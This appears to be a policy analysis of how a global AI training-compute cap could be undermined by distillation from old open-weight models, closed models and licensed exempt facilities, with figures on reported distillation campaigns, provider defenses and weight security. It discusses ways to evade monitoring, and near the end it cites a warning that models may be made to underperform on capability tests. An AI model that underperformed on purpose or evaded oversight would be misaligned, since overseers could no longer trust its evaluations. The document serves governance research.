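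The limit still allows a good deal of improvement. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so 10^23 FLOP is enough to train it on about 450 billion more tokens. For comparison, Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Anthropic's Claude, and cites researcher Nathan Lambert's view that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The limit does rule out the most compute-intensive upgrades, such as the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which probably took about six times as much compute as the limit allows.

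Enforcement is also harder for these models than for new ones. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 73 days to reach 10^23, so someone could break the post-training limit without using any monitored hardware. Limited memory offers some protection for the largest models, because training stores several extra numbers for every parameter, and sixteen H100s can't hold all of them for a model of R1's size. This protection is weaker for smaller models and for methods that train only a small set of added parameters.

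The decision to permit use was based on a judgment about the models of August 2025, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would also have to control inference if a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running. Open models have improved considerably since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks. It did so for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes show an attacker where to look, and this is far from designing a superintelligence. But it is a dangerous ability in a model that no one can withdraw, and anyone who adopts MIRI's draft would have to reconsider the decision to permit use in light of the models available at the time.

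### What an old teacher adds to a new student

The post-training limit applies to training the old model's parameters. A new student model has new parameters, so its developer may use up to 10^24 FLOP on its first training run, ten times what the draft allows for improving the teacher. The thresholds don't prevent the developer from using only the teacher's answers as training data for that run.

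Anyone can run the old model directly, but a developer might still distill it to fit most of its ability into a model that runs on cheaper hardware. The more serious reason to distill it is to surpass it. A student can combine the answers of several old models, learn from newer data, and use a better design, and the developer can then continue with whatever further training the rules permit. Learning from the old teacher saves much of the compute otherwise needed to reach its level.

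Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation makes training several times more efficient, though probably not ten times. The evidence for this is thin. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but other improvements also contributed. GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred the full model only 56 percent of the time, which also suggests an efficiency gain. However, OpenAI's smaller models are worse at recalling facts, and Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

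If the saving is fourfold, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP would be about as good as a model trained in the ordinary way with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A developer with access to existing open models could thus roughly make up the difference between MIRI's cap and the models that were already above it.

Under the draft, the treaty's technical body could prevent this in large runs by refusing to approve training on the outputs of above-cap models. Inspectors already see the training data of any run above 10^22 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues explicitly count data generation among the techniques that need approval. Smaller runs need no approval, though, and developers could still do a great deal of distillation in them. A rule against distillation from above-cap models at any scale would formally cover those runs, but inspectors would not see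 their training data.

### How long an old teacher stays ahead

As training methods improve, permitted models catch up with an old teacher, and a short formula gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Let C be the teacher's training compute, K the cap, and g the factor by which methods become more efficient each year. A run at the cap t years after the teacher's training is worth K × gᵗ operations with the methods used for the teacher. It matches the teacher when this equals C, so the lead in years is

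t = log(C / K) / log(g)

The table shows the result for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The threefold rate is the historical estimate used in Scher and colleagues' draft, and it comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others. The sixfold rate is twice that, and the rate of 1.5 illustrates a partly effective ban on algorithm research.

| Teacher | Compute relative to the cap | Lead at 1.5× a year | Lead at 3× a year | Lead at 6× a year |
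|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | 9.0 years | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
| A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 500 | 15.3 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |

A teacher's lead starts to shrink when the teacher is trained, even if the cap takes effect later. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, so its lead ends in late 2027 at the threefold rate and had already ended by the summer of 2026 at the sixfold rate. It would therefore pose little threat to a cap that took effect in 2028.

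The formula assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate, but a single discovery can raise it sharply. The 2024 study estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would shorten every lead in the threefold column by 1.8 years. But Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the transformer, save more compute in larger runs, so such a discovery could be less valuable under a cap. If most future innovations also save more in larger runs, permitted models will catch up more slowly than the historical rate suggests.

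The teacher may also improve, since its users can post-train it within the limit, connect it to better tools, or find better ways to prompt it. Scher and colleagues expect that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better on important tests. The formula compares the teacher with a single permitted run, but developers could combine several runs with long reasoning and catch up sooner. The formula also assumes a fixed cap. If the cap fell by two-thirds each year while efficiency tripled, the old teacher would keep its lead indefinitely.

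The formula is rough, as a comparison of two actual models shows. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. At the threefold rate, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's should have needed about four years to match Grok 4, but Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the ECI after six and a half months. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Distillation may also have contributed, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of training on Claude's outputs. If Kimi K2.5 owes much of its ability to stronger closed models, developers working under a cap without such teachers would catch up more slowly than Moonshot did.

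A regulator would do better to measure the lead than to calculate it. MIRI's draft already lets the technical body test models trained within the limits, to see what a given amount of compute achieves and adjust the thresholds. The body could run the same tests on the strongest old open-weight models. The difference in scores would show which old models were still worth distilling, and for which abilities.

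### Preventing the next release

The most effective measures are those taken before a model's weights are public, and the simplest is to set the cap earlier. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 on the ECI, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 eleven months later. That 9.4-point increase is larger than the 8-point gap between open and closed models, so waiting one more year could make the best open-weight teacher better than today's best closed model. The obstacle is political will, which Scher and colleagues concede governments don't yet have.

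Governments could instead stop new releases of above-cap weights while they negotiate the cap. This would need far fewer inspectors than a cap, because only a small number of companies can train these models and they release weights publicly. Companies could still offer the models as a service. They already change what they release for business reasons. Epoch AI describes Alibaba as leaning towards closed models and Meta as wavering, while Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success. A halt would have to include China, since most of the strongest open models come from there. It would also have to take effect as soon as governments announced it, because with several months' notice, companies could publish whatever they had and users could download it.

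The halt would take away some benefits of open models, which let people keep their data private and let outside researchers look for flaws. It could preserve most of these benefits by covering only weights above the proposed cap, so that smaller models remained available. MIRI's list of steps that governments could take today includes a narrower one, agreeing with China on standards for open-weight models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Such a standard might be easier to negotiate, but it would still let companies publish strong general teacher models that passed the weapons tests.

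### Making the existing models harder to use

Once the weights are out, governments can only make the models less convenient to obtain and run. They could order hosting sites to remove the files and commercial services to stop offering the models. Many people use open models only through these services and never download them. These orders would stop casual users and anyone who needs a reliable commercial supplier. They would do little to stop a developer who had kept a copy, and a developer who plans to distill a model has a strong reason to keep one.

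Limits on hardware face a similar problem because running a teacher takes so little of it. Generating 4 billion tokens with DeepSeek-R1 takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in roughly five hours at the speed MIRI's draft assumes, or in two days at a tenth of that speed. Scher and colleagues say the limit for unmonitored clusters might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. Even that limit would be too high, because R1 fits on about five H100s when each parameter is stored in half a byte, a common form of compression.

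Smaller teachers can run on consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for these cards match the best models from a year earlier or less. To stop people from running them, a government would have to supervise home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could do and consider morally undesirable. A ban on running above-cap open models in monitored data centers would be more practical. It would slow the production of very large datasets, but a dataset of a few billion tokens would still be easy to make.

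### Setting the cap with existing models in mind

Since the old models will remain available, a regulator should account for them when deciding how low the cap must be. It should ask what a developer can achieve with 10^24 FLOP and the strongest open-weight teachers, rather than with ordinary data, as is usually done. The technical body could find out by training such student models itself under supervision. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models about as good as the open models of 2025, and better ones as training methods improved.

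Lowering the cap far below 10^24 FLOP would provide more margin against such progress, but it wouldn't reduce the capabilities people already have. Someone limited to 10^23 FLOP for training could still run Kimi K2.6. If regulators consider the existing open models safe to use, they can set the cap to keep new models from going much beyond them. If they consider those models too dangerous, no limit on training will solve the problem, and they would have to control inference, including on the small clusters and home computers that MIRI's draft does not regulate.

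## Can closed models trained before the cap be kept from teaching others?

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer owns or rents, so a government can order the developer to withdraw it. Closed models will also be the strongest teachers when a cap takes effect. Competitors now catch up with them within months, partly by training larger models, which a cap would forbid. By the formula in the previous section, models trained under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would take about 3.8 years to catch up with GPT-5 if training methods became three times as efficient each year.

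MIRI's draft would let existing closed models keep running. Their abilities could then reach a student model if the developer distills its own model, outsiders collect answers through the paid service, or someone steals the weights.

### When the developer is the distiller

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Because a developer has the weights, it can use every form of distillation, and it can train the student on reasoning that customers never see. The account checks and altered outputs that providers use against outsiders don't affect the developer.

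A data center that serves the public would also hide the work well. The 10 billion tokens in the earlier cost example took 16 H100s about 35 hours. Ten thousand H100s would produce them in under four minutes at the same rate per chip, or in about half an hour at a tenth of that rate. An inspector who measured only how much inference a site performs would not notice. The developer might not even need to generate new text, because it could filter its stored customer conversations and train on those.

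A rule to keep these models from teaching others has to govern what the developer does with their outputs, and it has to define teaching broadly. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that people now use "distillation" to mean both copying a model's answers and using a strong model to judge a weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning. A ban on copying answers would still allow the second use.

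Research help is harder to classify. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and study model designs, as well as collecting Claude's answers. A developer could use its own old model for the same infrastructure and design work without putting any of the model's output into the student's training data. Limits on research into training methods, which MIRI's draft already proposes, seem better suited to preventing this than a rule on distillation.

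To enforce an internal rule, inspectors could require the developer to run the old model on separate machines and record everything that leaves those machines. They could then compare the records with the training data of new models. Inspectors don't see the training data for runs below MIRI's reporting threshold, so for those runs they would depend on the separation of the machines and on employees willing to report a breach.

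### What outsiders have collected

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its reply. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it says the campaigns broke its terms of service. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described larger campaigns. Infobae gives the September figures and lists seven accused developers, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad).

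| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period | What the developer sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported in February 2026 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewording |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported in February 2026 | Agent work, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported in February 2026 | Coding by agents, use of tools |
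| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Reasoning, to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | Reasoning, replies to its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Replies to its own customers' requests |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 | Reasoning, to train GLM models |

Distillers switch to the strongest teacher available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. After a cap, the strongest teacher on the market would be a closed model trained before the cap, and it would remain the strongest for years.

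Anthropic bases its February attributions on network addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases the observations of other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that data in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. That month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically harvested outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

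The companies making these accusations compete with the firms they accuse, and for months the public had only their word. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory that supported their claims. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory names six developers. The agencies say these firms have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

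DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. China's embassy in Washington described the American agencies' complaints as a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing concrete, an American official told Reuters, whose report appears in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

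### The White House memorandum and the law

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum accusing foreign organizations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable, but it imposes no penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American policy institute IAPS, asks for specific accountability mechanisms and a link to policy on advanced chips. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the memorandum as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models.

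A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign organizations that extract capabilities from American models, require a public list of them, and authorize sanctions. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate when Just Security analyzed it.

Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which American companies may not export certain goods without a license. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese developer of open-weight models to the list over distillation. In mid-November the Commerce Department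 only referred Reuters to earlier statements such as Bessent's, according to The Straits Times. Washington did announce tighter limits on chips that week.

Existing law is a weak basis for stopping distillation. Sokhansanj explains that distillation copies neither a model's code nor its weights, so copyright and patents hardly apply. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but any customer can see a model's ordinary outputs. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking a provider's terms of service doesn't usually violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although using false identities to get around a ban might. A treaty to stop distillation from above-cap models would therefore need its own prohibition, binding both the person who trains the student model and the company that sells the teacher's outputs.

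### How much the collected outputs contribute

Sokhansanj accepts that mass collection deserves a response but argues that nobody has shown how much it contributes to the abilities of Chinese models. He notes that in the February figures DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among the strongest in China. He proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, study whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities and whether existing open-weight models would serve just as well.

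The American agencies take the opposite view. According to WHDH, they call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak because scale shows how much the companies value the data but is little evidence of what their models gained from it. Even Just Security, which favors sanctions, says the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular developer.

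Sokhansanj's example has also weakened since he published it in July. Anthropic's September figure for DeepSeek, 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, is about 80 times the February total. Those exchanges suggest that DeepSeek found Claude's answers worth collecting, though they can't explain models it had already released. His comparison also counts only Claude, while OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of collecting its models' answers too. To settle the matter, someone would have to train the same model with and without the collected answers, as DeepSeek did with its Qwen students.

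How much distillation contributes today matters less for a cap. Chinese developers can currently train their own large models, and computing power may limit them more than access to Claude does. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Under a cap, no developer could use more compute to pass the ceiling, so an above-cap teacher would be worth more than it is now, even if Sokhansanj is right about the present.

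### What the defenses achieve and what they cost

Providers begin by verifying customers' identities, limiting how much each may use, and watching accounts for suspicious patterns. The American advisory lists several, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

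Anthropic's figures show why usage limits don't stop such networks. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged around 850 exchanges a day on each of its roughly 3,500 accounts, and Z.ai's averaged about 280 over ten days. A limit low enough to catch those accounts would also block programmers whose coding agents send hundreds of requests a day. Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six a day for each, and no usable limit is that low. Stricter identity checks would make new accounts harder to obtain, but everyone else would lose their anonymity.

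Some distillers get a closed model's outputs without opening an account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models. Those people were legitimate customers, so the provider had no reason to block them.

A second defense is to show customers less. Many providers have restricted access to token probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic give customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. This also takes away one way for ordinary customers to check how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards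 sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applied per user, a service with 100 million users could still wrongly flag up to 100,000 of them.

A cut of 90 percent or more may make copying a commercial rival unprofitable, but a cap requires a stricter standard. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 useful tokens, or 151 billion in three months. A 90 percent cut would leave 15 billion and a 99 percent cut 1.5 billion. With a 99 percent cut, a distiller operating at that scale would need about eight months to collect the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic's figures refer to reasoning, so the remaining tokens might each be less useful for training, but customers would still receive the finished answers and the commands that an agent runs.

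Protecting one model better can also lead attackers to target another. According to Infobae, Z.ai first targeted the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, found its defenses too hard to beat and turned to Opus 4.6. A developer under a cap would have to protect every above-cap model it still served, including old ones that earn little.

The third defense is to alter the answers themselves. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token, making its text worse training material. On grade-school mathematics problems, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40 percent, but it also lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 20 percent, a loss few paying customers would accept. Small, realistic changes in what the attacker could do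 were also enough to reverse the conclusion about whether the defense worked.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids the loss of quality. A second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning so that it still makes sense and leads to the correct answer but teaches students badly. The students' accuracy fell by up to 61.3 percent, with stronger students losing more, while the teacher did as well as before or better. Libon and colleagues list this method among those tested only against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the unaltered replies. They warn that a defense without further testing can give regulators false assurance. Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to plant watermarks, which may help to identify a student afterwards but don't prevent the copying.

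The advisory recommends a harsher variant for suspected distillers. Help Net Security reports that providers may switch these users to a less capable model without telling them. Users wrongly suspected would then get worse answers and would not know to appeal.

### Stealing the weights

Stolen weights are as useful for distillation as openly released ones and as hard to recall, so a single theft is enough to make a closed model usable as a teacher. WHDH cites a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group that hackers increasingly target AI companies' assets, including model weights.

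*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer can probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professional hackers who take easy opportunities. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 4 stops the standard operations of leading state hacking groups. Level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, which RAND imagines as up to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

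Old closed models would need level 5 security, because a state that wanted to evade the cap might well make stealing them a top priority. Companies have publicly committed to less. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard covered criminal groups and corporate spies but not states that specifically targeted the company, which puts the standard below level 4. Outsiders can't easily check later claims, because a company that described its defenses in detail would help attackers.

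A common measure against weight theft is to limit how much data can leave the servers, since weights are large files. This works less well against the theft of stored outputs, because a dataset large enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 takes up only about a fortieth as much space as its weights. A company that guards its weights but keeps years of conversations on ordinary servers leaves a good training set exposed.

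Serving a model commercially adds to the risk because the developer has to keep copies of the weights wherever the model runs, including on other companies' clouds. A model that nobody uses can be stored offline in one place. But it would have to stay secure for as long as it remained ahead of permitted models, and hacking tools would improve in the meantime.

### From a rule on training to a rule on use

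Since neither the old model nor the student's run breaks a limit on operations, a regulator can control this kind of distillation only by restricting who may query the old model, what they may do with its answers, and where its weights may be kept. Enforcing these rules on use would bring back the intrusion that MIRI's draft tried to avoid, because inspectors would need customer records and sometimes the conversations themselves. MIRI's slow cables wouldn't help, because an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry a 16-gigabyte distillation dataset in about two minutes.

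The mildest policy is to let providers keep serving the models but monitor their use. Customers would keep access and lose some privacy. Inspectors would have to confirm that the provider checks identities, investigates warnings and keeps conversations out of its own training data. They could also pose as distillers to test how much they could collect before the provider stopped them. Providers would need to share information about suspicious activity, since a distiller can spread its requests over several companies. Just Security reports that American developers already hesitate to do this for fear of antitrust law, so governments would have to explicitly permit it. Even then, some answers would leak, and the arithmetic above suggests that a patient distiller could collect enough of them.

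Governments could instead restrict the strongest models to vetted users, such as hospitals, research institutes and companies that agree to inspection. Most of the public and many small businesses would lose access, and the institutions that kept it would gain an advantage. There would be fewer customers, so inspectors could check each one's identity, its stored outputs and any models it trained. They would also have to watch for resale. The hard cases would be universities and software companies, which have good reasons to use the best model and the skills to distill it. Governments would separately have to decide whether to admit customers in states outside the agreement.

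Under sealed custody, nobody would use the model. The developer would encrypt the weights and hand them over for offline storage, with the key divided so that no single government or company could open them. Society would lose the service but could restore it in an emergency or after a change in the rules. Inspectors could confirm that the sealed file is the real model by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, with one recorded while the model was in service. Showing that no other copy exists would be much harder. Inspectors would have to trace backups, cloud copies, earlier versions saved during training and variants adapted for particular customers. They would also have to seal or destroy the model's stored conversations.

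Deletion goes further than custody, and Miotti's treaty would require it because the treaty bans possession of systems above its limit. Deletion permanently destroys an expensive asset, so no one can study the model or use it to test how far permitted models have advanced. Inspectors would still have to search for other copies, which is the difficult part of custody, and the developer would have a stronger motive to hide one. But no one can later steal or unseal a deleted copy, which matters if governments don't trust the custodian, or one another, to keep the model locked up for years. Neither measure removes answers that distillers have already collected.

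These choices needn't apply to every closed model or be permanent. A model no stronger than the best open-weight ones could stay on the market, since withdrawing it would deny distillers almost nothing. For the few that are clearly stronger, custody gives the best protection relative to its drawbacks, provided that governments can do without the service. The treaty's technical body could test the sealed models against permitted ones each year and release those that would no longer be useful for distillation.

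## What changes if licensed data centers may train above the cap?

Models trained before the cap lose value as teachers once permitted models catch up with them, but a data center licensed to exceed the cap could produce stronger teachers every year. Several proposals for a cap nevertheless include such licenses, for reasons ranging from safety research to keeping countries in the agreement.

### Why proposals make exceptions

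Researchers need very capable models to learn how to control them. *Taking control* argues that under a global cap, one international project could do this research without getting locked into a race. Other exemptions would preserve useful applications, such as medical technology. Another reason for exemptions is political, since countries that give up their own AI projects will want a share in whatever replaces them.

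Governments may want exemptions for defense as well. MIRI's draft doesn't grant one, but it allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would reserve the largest training runs for an international institution. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint laboratory to train above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others also propose a joint laboratory, but they would reserve work for it based on level of risk instead of training compute.

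### One consortium above the cap

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for a single exempt project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The Consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train above the cap, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger runs everywhere else.

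The Consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to reproduce their abilities in designs that researchers can understand and prove safe. If this worked, the Consortium would slowly build more capable models; otherwise, it would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

Its first products would be scientific results from narrow models like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Once staff had confirmed that a result was safe to release, every member could have it, because findings are easy to copy. General-purpose systems would come later, and member states could use them to automate a large part of the economy if the Consortium judged them controllable.

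The site would have no connection to the internet. Researchers would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks, and sign secrecy agreements that they could be imprisoned for breaking. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that this centralization could slow safety research and mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. In another variant, outside researchers could use some of the Consortium's computing power remotely. Either variant would make a teacher model harder to isolate.

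While the general models stay inside, outsiders receive only findings. Once member states deploy the models, many people can ask them questions and save the answers. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss how members should share the profits from deployment, but not how to stop users from training other models on the answers.

### Exemptions for particular activities

MIRI's draft has no joint project, but Article IV(4) lets the treaty's technical body authorize particular activities, only if its Director-General considers them safe. The article's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The United States and China, the initial members of the Executive Council, appoint the Director-General, and either can veto an authorization. The veto protects each government from an exemption that benefits only the other, but it also gives them a reason to trade approvals.

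An authorized developer may train above 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the body may grant a presumption of approval. Article IV(4) sets no upper limit on exempt runs, no expiry date, and no conditions on how anyone may use the finished model. The technical body could add such conditions to each authorization, but the draft doesn't require it to.

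### Many licensed developers

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, offers a third design. It recommends Plan A, under which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, several companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities, so that no single project gets far ahead. Data centers that train frontier models would publish their network designs and training methods, while those serving customers would stay private.

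Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify its work, as Rodriguez and Cox explain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a system in which at least 98.5 percent of China's chips sit at sites the American government can audit. China would have similar knowledge of American chips.

Plan A controls the pace of progress and sets no permanent ceiling, so distillation among the audited companies wouldn't defeat its purpose and might even help keep them at a similar level. The danger would come from a developer outside the audited sites who combined the published methods with answers collected from a frontier model. The plan's ban on open weights would at least keep the teacher's parameters from such a developer. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, written by a defender of the plan, says the plan would still work without the ban. A government that wanted a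 fixed ceiling would find this design the hardest to protect, because every licensed company that served customers could supply another teacher model.

### A teacher that keeps improving

Suppose that when a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect, an old model trained with 10^25 FLOP is still available, and a licensed facility trains a new model of the same size each year. If training methods become three times as efficient annually, runs at the cap overtake the old model in about two years. But the facility can use the better methods too, so its newest model keeps a tenfold lead in effective compute over runs at the cap, even if the facility adds no chips. If its computing power grows, the lead widens.

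The table shows how many times the cap a developer would have to spend, with each year's methods, to match each teacher.

| Years after the cap | Old model | Facility with constant compute | Facility that doubles its compute each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 10 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 10 | 320 |

Even if the facility's lead stays constant, its models keep improving. After three years, matching its newest model with the original methods would take 27 times as much compute as matching its first, even if the facility's own compute stayed the same. If the facility doubled its compute every year, it would take 216 times as much. A leak in the third year would therefore give away far more than a leak in the first, though these ratios overstate what a small student could learn because of the capacity gap.

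If limits on research stop everyone from improving training methods, the facility can advance only by using more compute. If they stop only outsiders, the facility's lead triples every year without any new chips. The Consortium could end up close to the second case, because it would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

A limit on the size of exempt runs would slow the rise. Bilge's upper limit is 250 times his general threshold, so his laboratory could still train a strong teacher. Regulators would also have to lower that limit over time, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose for the ordinary cap.

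Governments can write a licensed facility's rules before its first model exists, and they can shut the facility down, which gives it one advantage over the old models. But closing the facility would not recover a leaked model or a large set of that model's answers.

### Narrow and general models as teachers

What a student model could learn from an exempt model depends largely on what the exempt model does. A protein structure model takes a sequence of amino acids and returns the positions of atoms. A student could learn to predict protein shapes from millions of its answers, but those answers contain nothing about writing software or planning a project. A student trained on a driving model's commands would learn steering and braking. Distilling such a model spreads one ability, which the regulator has already examined in deciding whether to exempt the model.

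Some narrow abilities are dangerous in themselves. A model that designs medicines might also help someone design a poison, so the technical body would have to judge both how harmful the ability would be in anyone's hands and whether the licensed hospital or company could be trusted with it.

A general model answers questions on almost any subject and can show its reasoning. Its answers can train a student in mathematics, programming and research at the same time. A distiller can also choose questions that target whichever ability the student lacks.

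The same application label can cover both narrow and general models. "Medical technology" could mean a system that marks tumors on scans, or an artificial doctor that discusses any question in ordinary language. A company might also build a driving system on top of a general model that understands text and images. For the artificial doctor and the driving system, the exemption could cover training a general teacher model.

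MIRI's draft permits research on particular applications as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities, and the technical body could apply the same standard to exempt models. It could check the training data for broad collections of text and code, then test the finished model on subjects unrelated to its purpose. A model licensed for driving should lose that license if it can solve hard programming problems. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies may make models underperform on capability tests, and suggest briefly training a model on the tested task to reveal hidden abilities.

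Safety evaluations are the most difficult example in Article IV(4), because researchers can't find out whether a large general model is controllable by studying a protein model instead. Any exemption that lets them train a general model above the cap creates a general teacher, so it needs the strictest terms.

### What a license has to cover

A license to train a model above the cap also needs to specify who may use the model and for what. In an isolated laboratory, the permitted users could be named researchers whose sessions are recorded. Hospitals need wider access, but a narrow interface can limit what they get from the model. For example, a hospital might be able to submit a scan and receive a diagnosis, but not ask the model anything else.

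The license should also limit how much text leaves the site. If 500 researchers each took home 2,000 tokens of model output every working day, they would remove 250 million tokens in a year of 250 working days. At that rate, they would need 16 years to remove the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. A public service with a million users, each receiving 4,000 tokens a day, would release that many in one day.

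A volume limit protects less well against the theft of a single skill. Yang and colleagues greatly improved a student model's command-line work with only about 15,300 recorded tasks. Reviewers would therefore also have to check the content of what leaves, especially worked solutions, programs, and records of agents at work.

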